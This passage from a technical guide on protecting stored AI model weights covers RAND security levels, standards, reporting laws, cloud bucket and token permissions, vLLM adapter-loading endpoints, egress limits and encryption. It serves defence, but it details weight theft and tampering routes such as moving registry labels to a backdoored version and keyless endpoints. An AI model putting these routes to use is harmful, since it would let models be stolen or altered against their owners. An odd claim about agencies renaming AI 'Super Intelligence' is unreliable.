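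| SL2 | Servers only, never laptops; 256-bit encryption, with keys in a key management system | Several allowed, but the owner blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them | Relevant staff with hardware security keys, from the internal network or through a VPN | Outside the threat model |
| SL3 | Machines that no other organisation or less secure program shares | A few central locations; several people approve each new copy, including a senior executive | Only through software that makes copying difficult; no third-party service | Background checks for everyone; screening every six months for people with access |
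| SL4 | A physically separate setup with hardware limits on outgoing data | Every copy inside such a setup | Through simple, specialised hardware | Closer monitoring of people with access; no one or two people can reach the machines unapproved |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that cannot output the weights | Only in those two places | External connections to the isolated network only for critical production uses | Nobody works on the system alone; protection for staff whom a state might threaten |

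The step from SL2 to SL3 changes daily work the most, because even authorised researchers can no longer read the weights directly. RAND gives three ways for them to keep working. They can use reviewed services that return only a model's answers or certain training results, run any code they like on a server that limits how much data leaves it, or work freely on an isolated machine in a room where nobody may carry storage devices in or out. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs the full weights, so it meets none of these conditions.

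RAND allows at most 100 people to use the data-limited server, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to make copies. Some of its experts wanted to limit total access to a few dozen people at most, but others thought this impractical or unjustified. Better interfaces would ease the dispute, because people who can use a model without being able to read its file pose less risk.

Higher levels also require more independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if every other layer fails. SL3 needs two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

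RAND calls these lists benchmarks, not a compliance standard. An owner may achieve the same protection with different measures, but strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another.

### Storage controls in RAND's later guide

The 2024 levels address theft, so an owner worried about tampering needs more. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* covers both. Its short page on deployment has six controls for weights, all concerned with encryption, restricted access and storage on secure servers. The full table in RAND's appendix has 19, and the additional ones include:

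- regular backups in secure locations
- a central inventory of models in use, with rules for who may access them
- isolated weight storage, on systems separated from the rest of the network
- regular integrity checks with hashes, checksums and digital signatures
- regular scans and software updates for the systems that manage the weights

Someone who reads only the short page would miss backups and integrity checks, which are the main defences against tampering. An owner should protect backups at least as strongly as the originals, and keep one made before any suspected intrusion.

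The guide doesn't vary its controls by type of attacker. "Encrypt model weights" applies equally to a clinic and a frontier developer, and the guide doesn't specify who should hold the keys. It works best as a checklist after the owner has chosen a target from the 2024 security levels.

### Official guidance and its status

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies abroad issued guidance called *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. They recommend isolating stored weights in a protected vault, a separate restricted zone or a hardware security module (a device built to guard secrets). They also recommend hardening the interfaces that programs use to access the weights, and checking the origin and integrity of model files with signatures and checksums. The guidance is advice for organisations that run AI systems,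 and they face no penalty for ignoring it.

Britain's government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security in January 2025. The code became the basis for work at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which first published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as a technical specification in April 2025. The trade association techUK, in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, traces the specification's successor to the British code and to earlier guidelines from CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

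That successor is the European standard EN 304 223, version 2.1.1, which ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It covers deployed systems built on deep neural networks, including generative AI, and excludes systems that academics build only for research. Its adoption doesn't make compliance a legal duty, but a customer can require compliance in a contract.

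The standard has 13 principles. The most relevant to stored models are identifying, tracking and protecting assets (principle 5), securing infrastructure (6) and the supply chain (7), documenting models (8), and disposing properly of data and models (13). Security plans often omit disposal, but an old adapter may still reveal training data after it has been replaced. A separate ETSI specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess whether a system conforms. An auditor who says a product "meets EN 304 223" should be able to show the results of such an assessment.

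The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. It is preparing overlays, which select and adapt these controls for particular uses of AI. NIST announced the plan in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* and released the concept paper in August 2025.

The overlays are still drafts. On 8 January 2026 NIST released an annotated outline for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, and asked for comments by 13 February. According to NIST (2026), the material will go into two reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), lists no finished overlay. An overlay for AI developers would be more relevant to protecting checkpoints, but NIST (2025) describes the mapping of controls to developers' practices as "resources pending".

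An owner can still use SP 800-53 itself, and NIST lets organisations adopt as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they like. Searching for "SI systems" may also turn up the project, because under a recent notice, federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

### Legal duties and incident reports

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all deal with frontier models. The table lists them as adopted or signed, and a developer should check for later amendments.

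| Text | Whom it covers | Weight security | Reports after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Providers that sign it, for models with systemic risk; the AI Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ training operations | A stated class of attackers to withstand; measures such as a register of storage locations, access monitoring and encryption | A first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights |
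| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | A public framework describing how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer | A report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
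| New York RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Large frontier developers | Published safety and security protocols | A report within 72 hours, once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to maintain adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents. Signing the voluntary European code is one way to show compliance. The code's security commitment ends when a provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it does not cover models less capable than one anyone can already download.

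Under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier checkpoint and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by listing theft of weights and unauthorised access to them as reportable incidents if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed it on the basis of amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so developers should take the definition of an incident from the amended law, not from summaries of the original bill.

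An ordinary company that fine-tunes a small public model falls far below these thresholds. Its duties come mainly from contracts, data protection law and the rules of its industry. Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach of personal data. Whether a stolen adapter counts as such a breach depends partly on whether someone could recover personal data from it. Running the membership test on the adapter before any theft gives the company evidence on this question, without which it may have to assume by the deadline that the data is recoverable.

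### What AI companies promise and what outsiders can check

Frontier developers publish policies that tie security to what a model can do. RAND observed in 2024 that these policies often named the attackers to resist but had no concrete plans for security measures. They became more specific in 2025:

- **Anthropic** announced in May 2025 that it had applied its ASL-3 standard to the model Claude Opus 4. The standard aimed to stop most non-state attackers from stealing weights, but not state attackers with a specific interest in the company or highly sophisticated insiders. One measure limited the rate at which data could leave the systems that held the weights.
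- **OpenAI**'s Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required security controls for models that reached its "High" capability level. Examples included access management, layered defences and audits.
- **Google DeepMind**'s Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale and recommended a security level for each dangerous capability.

These statements are evidence of what each company intended in 2025. Companies revise their frameworks and sometimes weaken their promises, so a customer who relies on a framework should save a dated copy and compare it with the current version. SB 53 gives these frameworks some legal weight by forbidding large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they carry them out.

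Outsiders can check which attackers a company says it can withstand, which it excludes, and what has changed between versions. They usually can't count the copies of a model or see who has permission to read them. A report by named outside testers is better evidence if it describes what information and access the testers had. For SL3, RAND recommends giving an expert outside team the system's design and code, along with employee credentials to imitate an insider. Without those credentials, even a good test result is weak evidence of protection against insiders.

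The available estimate for the industry as a whole comes from one person, Thiergart, who co-leads a task force of about 40 people working towards SL5. In May 2025, she estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4, while some seemed much lower. She said nobody had stated this publicly, and she gave no scores for individual companies.

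Thiergart also said in the talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. SL2 forbids this, which is a reason to lower the estimate somewhat. The estimate is about eighteen months old, and companies may have improved since, but a customer would need evidence from the particular company to assume so.

### Where the levels stop fitting small files

RAND wrote its levels for models of a terabyte or more. Some of the measures, most clearly the limits on outgoing data, fail for an 84 MB adapter.

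One SL3 option gives each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month. A dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take out a 1 TB checkpoint at that rate, but could take out the adapter almost twelve times in the first month. RAND's other example, a server limited to 400 KB an hour, would delay the theft of the adapter by less than nine days.

Scaling the limit to the file's size creates the opposite problem, because a limit tight enough to prevent the theft would make the model almost useless. RAND suggests that SL4 systems release no more than about 5 per cent of the weights' size in a year, which is 4.2 MB for the adapter. If the model's answers averaged 2,000 characters, it could produce about 2,100 a year, or fewer than six a day.

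RAND warned that rate limits might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous. For adapters, preventing people from opening the file while still letting them send questions to the model works better than rate limits. An alarm on every download is also practical, because few people have reason to download the finished adapter.

The staffing requirements don't scale down either. SL3 calls for a security team of at least 24 people or 5 per cent of all employees, whichever is larger, so a company with 12 employees would need a security team twice its size. It can hire outside specialists for some of the work, but SL3 also bars third-party services from accessing the weights. Many small companies depend on such services to train and run their models.

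Most SL2 measures remain affordable. Hardware security keys, managed encryption and a ban on laptop copies cost little compared with a custom data centre, and large cloud providers already meet RAND's requirement for guarded buildings. Small files make a few measures easier. For example, RAND suggests placing a fake copy of the weights where nobody has reason to open it, so that any access triggers an alert, and a fake adapter takes up only 84 MB. Many of RAND's experts doubted that such decoys work, though, so an owner shouldn't give up a real control to pay for one.

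The main threat SL2 leaves out is insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A small organisation should therefore add controls against a single dishonest employee without claiming to have reached SL3.

### Choosing a target for a hospital's adapter

Suppose a hospital removes names and record numbers from 10,000 discharge letters, then trains a rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on them. The hospital runs the model on its own server to draft summaries of patients' notes, and a doctor reads each summary before using it.

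The likely attackers are criminals looking for patient data or credentials, and employees with access to the server. They belong to OC2 and OC3. A state might attack the hospital, but it would gain little from this adapter because the base model is public and the task is ordinary.

The damage from theft would come from anything the adapter revealed about patients, since a rare disease or an unusual accident mentioned in a letter can identify someone even after names are removed. The hospital would lose little in training expenses. Tampering could do more harm, because an altered model might omit an allergy from one summary in a thousand and a busy doctor might not notice. The hospital should therefore set a stricter target for integrity than for secrecy, and set both for each kind of file.

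| File | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Public base model | Not needed | Strict, because a change can affect every summary |
| Adapter and its configuration | SL2, with added controls against insiders | Strict |
| Tokenizer files and chat template | Usually not needed | Strict |
| Training checkpoints | Same as the adapter, until deletion | Strict while the hospital may resume training or release one |
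| Discharge letters | The hospital's rules for patient records | Strict before any new training run |

The hospital can then write down a target that somebody can test:

1. A criminal with one employee's password cannot download the adapter or replace any model file.
2. No employee acting alone can put a changed model into use.
3. The server refuses to load any file that differs from the approved version.
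4. The hospital can restore the last approved version within a working day.

The first statement comes from SL2, which requires a hardware key as well as a password. The second is based on SL3's requirement that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code, extended here to model files. The third adapts another SL3 measure, in which the owner regularly compares software with a protected reference copy. RAND proposed that comparison for the software guarding the weights, but noted that owners could extend it to the integrity of the whole system. The fourth depends on the backups in RAND's later guide.

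RAND generally advises completing one level before paying for parts of the next, but the hospital takes two measures from SL3 early. This is reasonable because RAND ordered its levels by how hard they make it to steal a model, whereas for the hospital a change to the model is more dangerous than theft. Two approvals and a file check also cost far less than the rest of SL3.

The hospital expects OC3 attackers but does not meet SL3 in full, so a capable criminal group could probably still steal the adapter. The hospital accepts that risk because the file is replaceable and contains no names. It can defend this choice to an auditor only if it has tested how much the adapter reveals. If the membership test reliably identifies patients' letters, the hospital should retrain with stronger privacy protection before spending more on storage security.

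The hospital would need a higher protection target if it let the model order drugs without a doctor's review, or if it supplied the adapter to forty other hospitals. One successful act of tampering would then affect many more patients, and fewer people would be in a position to notice it. If the hospital moved the adapter to an outside provider, the four statements could stay the same, but the provider would have to agree to meet them and give the hospital the right to test whether it does.

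## Setting permissions on stored models

The insurance company from the inventory keeps its claims adapter in an S3 bucket, records releases in a model registry and runs the model on a small serving cluster. Suppose it sets itself much the same target as the hospital: a criminal with one stolen password can't copy or replace the adapter, and no employee acting alone can put a changed model into use. Permissions do most of the work, and the company can set them in this order:

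1. Block public access to the bucket.
2. Give every program and person a separate identity with only the rights it needs.
3. Let the training job create new versions but not replace old ones.
4. Use credentials that expire, and limit any remaining tokens to one repository.
5. Require two people to approve a release, and name its exact version in the deployment.
6. Lock approved versions against deletion.
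7. Protect the servers' disks and administrative commands.
8. Attempt everything that should fail, and check the logs.

A gap in an early step can make later ones ineffective. For example, strictly limiting the training job's permissions does little to protect the models if the bucket that stores them is open to the internet.

### Blocking public access

New S3 buckets are private, but anyone who can edit a bucket's policy can make the bucket public. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a setting called Block Public Access that overrides such policies. It is on by default for buckets created since 28 April 2023, according to AWS's *ACCT.08*, so the company needs to check its older ones. The company can also set the block once for all its accounts, an option announced in AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* (2025), and accounts that join the organisation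 later inherit the setting.

The block doesn't affect a policy that names a particular outside account, such as a supplier's. The company has to look for such policies separately and remove any it no longer needs.

### Five identities and their rights

RAND's storage guide recommends access based on roles and privileges but doesn't name the roles. The table gives one workable set of roles for the bucket, assuming that every adapter version gets its own path, such as `claims-adapter/v7/`, and that the files there never change.

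| Identity | List | Read | Create | Overwrite | Delete | Change permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | No | Base model only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Approver | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Server | No | Base model and adapters | No | No | No | No |
| Auditor | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Administrator | Yes | No | No | No | After the lock expires | Yes |

The trainer is the account that runs the training job. It needs permission to read the base model and create a new adapter version. It can't read finished adapters, so an intruder who takes over the job can't collect them. It doesn't need permission to list files, because the job's settings give the base model's location and the new version's name. It also can't overwrite or delete files, which would put approved versions at risk, or change permissions, which would let the job lift its own limits. A long training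 run may need an exception so that it can read its own checkpoints to resume after a crash. The company can allow that within the run's own directory.

Approvers can list and read the candidates to test the model and examine its settings. They cannot create, overwrite or delete files, since they might then change a version after testing it. They also cannot change permissions, which would let them get around that restriction. Read access still lets an approver copy the adapter, so a company with stricter secrecy requirements could have approvers query the candidate through a test server instead.

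A model server doesn't need to change stored weights, so it gets none of the four rights that alter files or permissions. It reads the base model and the adapters it runs. The deployment gives it their exact names, so it doesn't need the right to list files. Without that right, an intruder on the server has to guess the names of any other files.

An auditor checks which files and versions exist, who can access them and who has accessed them. This requires the file list, the access policies and the logs, but not the weights. If the auditor wants to recompute a hash, a program can do it and report only the result. An auditor who could create, overwrite or delete files, or change permissions, could alter the evidence.

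The administrator who manages permissions needs the file list to see what each policy covers. The administrator also deletes old versions once their lock expires, although a scheduled rule can do this instead. Neither task requires reading or uploading weights, so the table denies the administrator both rights. These denials are weaker than the others in the table because someone who can change permissions can grant themselves the missing rights. The company should therefore require a second person's approval for policy changes and send the logs to an account the administrator doesn't control.

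### Creating versions without replacing them

Google's cloud storage has separate permissions for creating and deleting objects, and overwriting an object requires both. According to a comment in Google's code, *Storage API IAM policy definitions*, the Object Creator role lets its holder create objects but not delete or overwrite them, which suits the trainer. Google Cloud's *IAM roles for Cloud Storage* shows that an older role, Legacy Bucket Owner, lets its holder create, overwrite and delete objects and edit the bucket's access policy.

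On S3, the `s3:PutObject` permission covers both creating and overwriting files, so the company has to add a condition to prevent overwriting. If a program attaches an `If-None-Match` header to an upload, S3 rejects the upload when the bucket already has a current file of that name. An intruder would leave the header out, so the bucket's policy must refuse uploads that lack it. AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets* gives sample policies.

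One of those samples grants the right to upload only if the header is present. S3 combines all the grants an identity has, so a second policy with an unconditional grant would still let the trainer overwrite files. A rule that denies uploads without the header is safer because a denial overrides every grant. S3 receives large uploads in parts, and the intermediate steps can't carry the header, so the rule has to exempt them. S3 checks the condition when the program completes the upload.

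The enforced condition also blocks copying within S3 to the protected location. An approval process that copies files from a "candidates" folder to a "releases" folder would stop working if the condition covered "releases". The insurance company avoids this by leaving each file where the trainer put it and recording the approval in the registry.

The trainer must not have permission to delete files, even in a bucket that keeps old versions. When a program deletes a file there without naming a version, S3 hides the file behind a placeholder called a delete marker. An upload with `If-None-Match` succeeds if the current version is a delete marker, according to AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes*. A trainer that could delete files could therefore hide version 7 of a model and upload a different file under the same name.

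An intruder who controls the training job can still create a version 8 before the real job does. The real job's upload then fails with error 412, "Precondition Failed". A script that responds by trying the next free number would conceal the intrusion, so the job should stop and alert somebody.

### Lifetime and scope of credentials

A permanent access key works until someone cancels it, which is why the keys stolen from Fireworks were worth reselling. Cloud providers can issue temporary credentials instead. On AWS, a program that assumes a role gets credentials that last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, and standard software renews them while the job runs. The trainer and the servers should both use temporary credentials so that neither needs a stored key.

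Short-lived credentials protect against someone finding them later in old scripts and logs. They do little against a thief who acts at once, because an hour is enough time to copy an 84 MB adapter. Narrow permissions help in both cases, because someone who steals the trainer's credentials can download only the base model, which is already public.

A Hugging Face token with the general read role can read every private repository its owner can read, including those of the owner's organisations. A token with the write role can also change any repository its owner can change. A fine-grained token can be limited to a single model. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* recommends using only fine-grained tokens in production, with a separate one for each application so that cancelling one doesn't interrupt the others.

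In July 2026 Hugging Face introduced ready-made sets of permissions for access tokens, such as Read-Only and CI/CD (*Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026). These save time, but the page for creating tokens also lets a user give a token access to a whole organisation with one click, while a server that runs one adapter needs access only to that adapter's repository. Hugging Face's storage system issues separate tokens for the actual transfers, each limited to one repository and branch (*Authentication and Authorization*), but these don't solve the problem because a program with a broad hub token can request one for every repository it can access.

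Automated release jobs can run without a stored token. Since June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026), a job on GitHub, GitLab or a company's own build system can prove its identity to the hub and receive a short-lived token. An unofficial copy of Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* states that this token lasts one hour and works for one repository. A training job that runs outside such a system still needs a stored token. The company should limit that token to a separate repository for release candidates, because anyone who can write to the release repository can change its default branch.

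Administrators on the hub's paid Team and Enterprise plans can reject general read and write tokens, or require approval of each fine-grained token. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* notes that tokens created by administrators skip the approval, so the company still has to watch those. An Enterprise administrator can revoke a leaked token's access to the organisation, but the token still works for its owner's other repositories. The right choice for a real leak is Hugging Face's public address, where anyone who finds a leaked token can submit it and cancel it everywhere.

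### Approving and naming a release

Under the table's rules, the trainer can upload a malicious adapter but can't put it into use. Doing so requires a change to the deployment, the file that specifies which model the servers load. The company keeps this file in a code repository that accepts a change only after two people other than the change's author have approved it. A release program with its own identity then applies the change to the registry and the cluster, and nobody else can write to either. A single administrator must not be able to turn off the approval rule.

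People often overlook the registry's labels. A registry may let users attach a label such as "latest" or "production" to a version, and servers set to load "latest" load whichever version has that label. Someone who moves the label from version 7 to version 5 changes which model the servers load without changing any file. Every stored hash still matches, and the bucket's logs record no upload. The servers load version 5 at their next restart, even if it was a rejected candidate with a backdoor.

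Deployments should therefore name an exact version. On S3 this is the path and version ID, and on Hugging Face it is a commit ID (which identifies a recorded state of the repository) instead of the branch `main`. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) recommends naming adapters by their SHA-256 hash for the same reason. The deployment must also name the base model's version, which the adapter's configuration file may leave blank. Labels remain useful for people browsing the registry.

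Naming the version works only if the server software applies it to every file. vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, didn't always do this. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code*, a copy of the security advisory, lists several cases. For the speech model Kimi-Audio, vLLM loaded the main weights from the chosen version but part of the audio component from the repository's default version. The advisory doesn't report that anyone exploited the flaw, and vLLM's developers have fixed it. The listed cases don't include an ordinary Llama checkpoint in safetensors format. Operators could have protected even the affected models by downloading every file in advance, checking the set and blocking the servers' access to the hub.

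### Keeping versions and locking them

With versioning on, S3 keeps the old file when somebody uploads a new one under the same name. This makes recovery possible, but an identity with the right to delete versions can still destroy the history. Object Lock, a feature that works only in buckets with versioning, prevents that for a period the owner sets. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes:

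- **Governance mode** stops most users from deleting a locked version or changing its lock, but anyone with a special bypass permission can do both. The S3 web console sends the bypass request by default, so a user with that permission can delete a locked version without taking any extra step.
- **Compliance mode** has no bypass. Nobody can shorten the lock, not even the account's root user, and the only way to delete the version early is to delete the whole AWS account.

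Compliance mode protects better against a stolen administrator password, but it can conflict with a duty to erase personal data, since the claims adapter may reveal something about the letters it was trained on. The company can lock each approved release in compliance mode for 90 days and extend the lock while the release is in use. S3 allows extensions in either mode. A bucket policy can cap the lock period so that a typing error doesn't lock a file for years. Locking every training checkpoint would waste storage, because a single run can write more than a terabyte.

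A lock protects one version from deletion but doesn't stop anyone with upload rights from adding a newer one. A server that requests the file by name alone then gets the newer version, even though the locked original is still stored. S3 has a separate permission, `s3:GetObjectVersion`, for requests that include a version ID. If the server has this permission but not the ordinary `s3:GetObject`, any request without a version ID fails.

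### Directories on the servers' disks

Once a server has downloaded the model, the operating system's permissions, rather than the bucket's policy, protect that copy. On Unix systems, including Linux, a file's permissions control who can change its contents, but the directory stores its name and which file that name refers to. Someone with write permission on the directory can therefore generally delete a read-only file and put another in its place under the same name.

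If members of a group called `ml` can write to the directory that holds `adapter_model.safetensors`, any of them can replace the adapter, even if the file itself is read-only for everyone. Write access to the parent directory would also let them rename the whole directory and create a new one in its place. The sticky bit limits deletion and renaming to the file's owner, the directory's owner and the root user, but removing write permission along the entire path is simpler. A separate program should download the approved files, and the server should read them through a read-only mount, which blocks all changes regardless of file permissions.

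The read-only mount can't cover the cache where vLLM writes compiled code. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that vLLM loads cached files without checking their integrity, and that some are in formats that can run code. Only the account that runs vLLM should be able to read or write to that cache. Models downloaded from the hub normally go into a separate Hugging Face cache, so protecting only vLLM's directory leaves the weights exposed.

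### Servers that load adapters on request

vLLM can load adapters when it starts or while it is running. At startup the operator lists each adapter's name and path in the launch command, so a new adapter needs a restart and passes through the approval process. That suits the insurance company, which releases a new adapter every few months. A provider with hundreds of customers may not be able to restart a server for each change. vLLM leaves runtime loading off by default, and vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* advises against it in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. Some software for managing clusters depends on it anyway. AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading*, for example, lists the setting as a prerequisite.

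#### Who may call the loading endpoint

vLLM can load adapters through an endpoint, a server address that accepts one kind of request. The request gives the adapter's name and path, and an optional setting replaces the weights behind a name already in use without changing the registry or the approved file. vLLM requires its API key for this endpoint but accepts the same key for ordinary questions, so every client who can question the model can also load an adapter. An attacker can load an adapter, use it and unload it, and Red Hat warns that the log may contain only ordinary successful requests.

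The key also doesn't protect several endpoints. According to vLLM's guide, `/update_weights`, which changes the running model's weights, and `/invocations`, which answers questions, need no key. The optional gRPC interface, on a separate port, has no authentication. The guide lists `/inference/v1/generate` both as protected and as usable by an attacker without a key, so an operator should test whether it requires one.

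*CVE-2026-48746*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a way to use even the API's protected endpoints without the key in versions from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0. On a server with runtime loading switched on, that would have included the loading endpoint.

For these reasons, the key shouldn't be the only barrier. vLLM's developers recommend a reverse proxy, a program that sits in front of the server and forwards only the requests on an approved list. The insurance company's proxy forwards only questions. A provider that needs runtime loading can forward loading requests only from its administrators or cluster controller. A firewall then has to block every other route to the server.

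Red Hat gives a network rule for this on Kubernetes, which manages programs across a cluster, and says the rule also blocks developers' port-forwarding. But port-forwarding reaches the program from inside its own network space, where such rules usually don't apply, so the operator should separately withdraw developers' permission to port-forward.

#### Which paths it may read

A caller who can name any path can try to load any adapter that the server's account can read, including another customer's. The defence is to limit that account to a read-only directory of approved adapters, with no access to home directories, shared folders or temporary files. vLLM also has plugins that look for an adapter whenever a request contains an unfamiliar model name. One searches a single local directory, and the other searches a fixed list of Hugging Face repositories. Both narrow the choice of files, but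 they also let an ordinary question trigger loading, so blocking the loading endpoint isn't enough to prevent it. The vLLM project describes the Hugging Face plugin as insecure and unsuitable for production.

Other servers can load adapters from a wider range of locations. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the documentation for its Dynamo software, lists local files, S3 buckets and Hugging Face repositories as sources. An operator has to restrict each one separately, with file permissions for local files, the server's cloud role for S3 and a block on connections to Hugging Face.

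#### How to keep customers apart

Suppose the insurance company starts drafting letters for two brokers, each with an adapter on the same base model. In vLLM, a request selects an adapter by name, in the field that would otherwise name the model. The server also lists all loaded adapters and where each is stored. If both brokers have a working key, the first can find the second's adapter in the list and use it. The first broker can then run the query-based attacks on training data described earlier, even without access to the adapter file.

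The proxy can prevent this by identifying the broker from its credentials and setting the adapter's name itself, ignoring any name in the request. It should also refuse requests for the list. Separation within one server still depends on that server's software being free of errors. Red Hat's *Cross-User Data Leakage via Integer Overflow* (August 2026) recorded a medium-severity vLLM flaw that could leak data between users.

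A separate server for each broker is safer, but every server needs its own 16 GB copy of the base model in memory. The extra memory is justified for adapters trained on brokers' private letters, while those trained on published product manuals can reasonably share a server.

### Slowing outbound traffic

A limit on outgoing data gives defenders time to notice a theft. The time to copy a file is

t = 8S / R

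where S is the file's size in bytes, R is the limit in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. For the 84 MB adapter at 10 megabits a second, t = 8 × 83,886,080 / 10,000,000, or about 67 seconds.

| File | Time at 10 Mbit/s | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Limit needed for a one-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, 84 MB | 67 seconds | 11 minutes | 7.8 kbit/s |
| Base model, 16 GB | 3.6 hours | 36 hours | 1.5 Mbit/s |
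| Training checkpoint, 112 GB | 25 hours | 10 days | 10.4 Mbit/s |

A limit of 10 megabits a second could give a security team time to stop the theft of a private full-sized model, but the adapter could be copied before anyone read the alert. Delaying the adapter's theft by a day would require a limit of 7.8 kilobits a second. The server could still send a 3,000-character letter about every three seconds, which might be enough for a small office. A month's delay would require a limit of one letter every minute and a half.

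Thieves can also shorten these times. Rounding the base model's weights to four bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size, so the transfer takes 54 minutes at 10 megabits a second. If the limit applies to each machine separately, a thief who controls ten machines can send ten pieces at once. A limit on the company's network doesn't slow someone who downloads directly from S3 with a leaked key. The bucket's policy should therefore allow requests only from the company's private network, in line with RAND's advice to restrict network access for storing and transferring weights.

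Restricting destinations protects the adapter better than restricting speed. A model server answers requests that arrive through the proxy and rarely needs to open its own connections, so the company can block all outgoing connections except those to the bucket and the logging system. It should also limit the bucket connection to its own buckets, or an intruder could upload the adapter to another customer's bucket.

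### Testing the permissions

The company should run these tests with the real identities and a dummy adapter. Before each forbidden request, it should make an allowed one with the same credentials, because an expired credential also causes a refusal, which can make a broken policy appear to work.

| Test | Expected result | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer uploads a new version with the header | 200, success | Upload by the trainer, with the file's name |
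| Trainer uploads to the same name with the header | 412, precondition failed | Failed upload by the trainer, status 412 |
| Trainer uploads to the same name without the header | 403, access denied | Refused upload by the trainer, status 403 |
| Trainer deletes the file | 403 | Refused deletion by the trainer |
| Server reads the approved version by its ID | 200 | Download by the server, with the version ID |
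| Server reads the file without a version ID | 403 | Refused download by the server |
| Outsider without credentials reads the file | 403 | Refused anonymous request |
| Administrator permanently deletes a locked version | 403 | Refused deletion, with the version ID |
| User sends a general read token to the organisation's hub page, where policy requires fine-grained tokens | 403 | The hub's error message in the program's own log |
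| Customer calls the loading endpoint or `/update_weights` | Refusal by the proxy | Blocked address and the customer's identity in the proxy's log |
| Server's account renames a file in the model directory | "Permission denied" or "Read-only file system" | Failed rename, if the system's audit log covers that directory |
| Release program moves "latest" to a test version and restarts a server | Server loads the version named in the deployment | Label change in the registry's log; exact version in the server's log |

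In the overwrite tests, a 412 shows only that S3 blocks the overwrite when a program sends the header. If the upload without the header succeeds, the policy isn't requiring the header, and anyone who takes over the training job can replace approved files.

A deletion test has to name the locked version. If the administrator deletes the file without naming a version, S3 reports success but only adds a delete marker. The locked version still exists, but programs that request the file by name no longer find it.

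Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* lists 401 as the response to a request without an API key and 403 for one with a wrong key. The company should send both kinds of request to every endpoint the proxy forwards, and repeat the test after each vLLM upgrade, since a new release may add endpoints.

S3 doesn't record individual downloads unless the owner turns on logging. Its server access logs give the requester, operation, file and status, but they can arrive hours late, and AWS doesn't guarantee that they are complete. CloudTrail, AWS's audit service, usually delivers its records within minutes, but the owner has to set it to record object requests and pay for it. The company needs CloudTrail's faster records for its alarm on adapter downloads by anyone except the server. If a test request is correctly refused but not logged, the permission works, but nobody would learn of a real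 attempt.

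## Encrypting stored models and controlling the keys

Encryption makes a file unusable without a key. It adds protection beyond file permissions only when some of the people and programs that can read the file can't get the key. Large cloud providers encrypt stored files by default, but automatically decrypt them for any user or program with permission to read them. This protects an adapter if someone steals a disk from the data centre, but not if they use a leaked access token to download it.

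The insurance company can close this gap in two ways. It can have the provider encrypt the bucket with a key that has its own access policy, so that a download fails unless the requester is also allowed to use the key. Or it can encrypt the adapter before uploading it. In both cases a thief needs two permissions, one for the file and one for the key. Encrypting before upload also prevents the storage provider's staff from reading the adapter, if the company keeps the key somewhere else.

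Permission to read stored files and permission to decrypt them have to be kept in different places. The key stolen from Fireworks let the attacker read Cursor's shared bucket. If Cursor had encrypted the records, the attacker would have copied only unreadable data, unless Fireworks had stored the decryption credentials with the storage key.

### Envelope encryption

Sending a 112 GB training checkpoint to a key service for encryption would be slow and would show the service the weights. Envelope encryption avoids this by using two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key, which never leaves the key service, encrypts the data key. For the claims adapter it works like this:

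1. The training job asks the key service for a data key. The service generates 256 random bits and returns them in two forms, plain and encrypted with the master key.
2. The job encrypts the adapter with the plain data key, uploads the result together with the encrypted data key, and erases the plain one.
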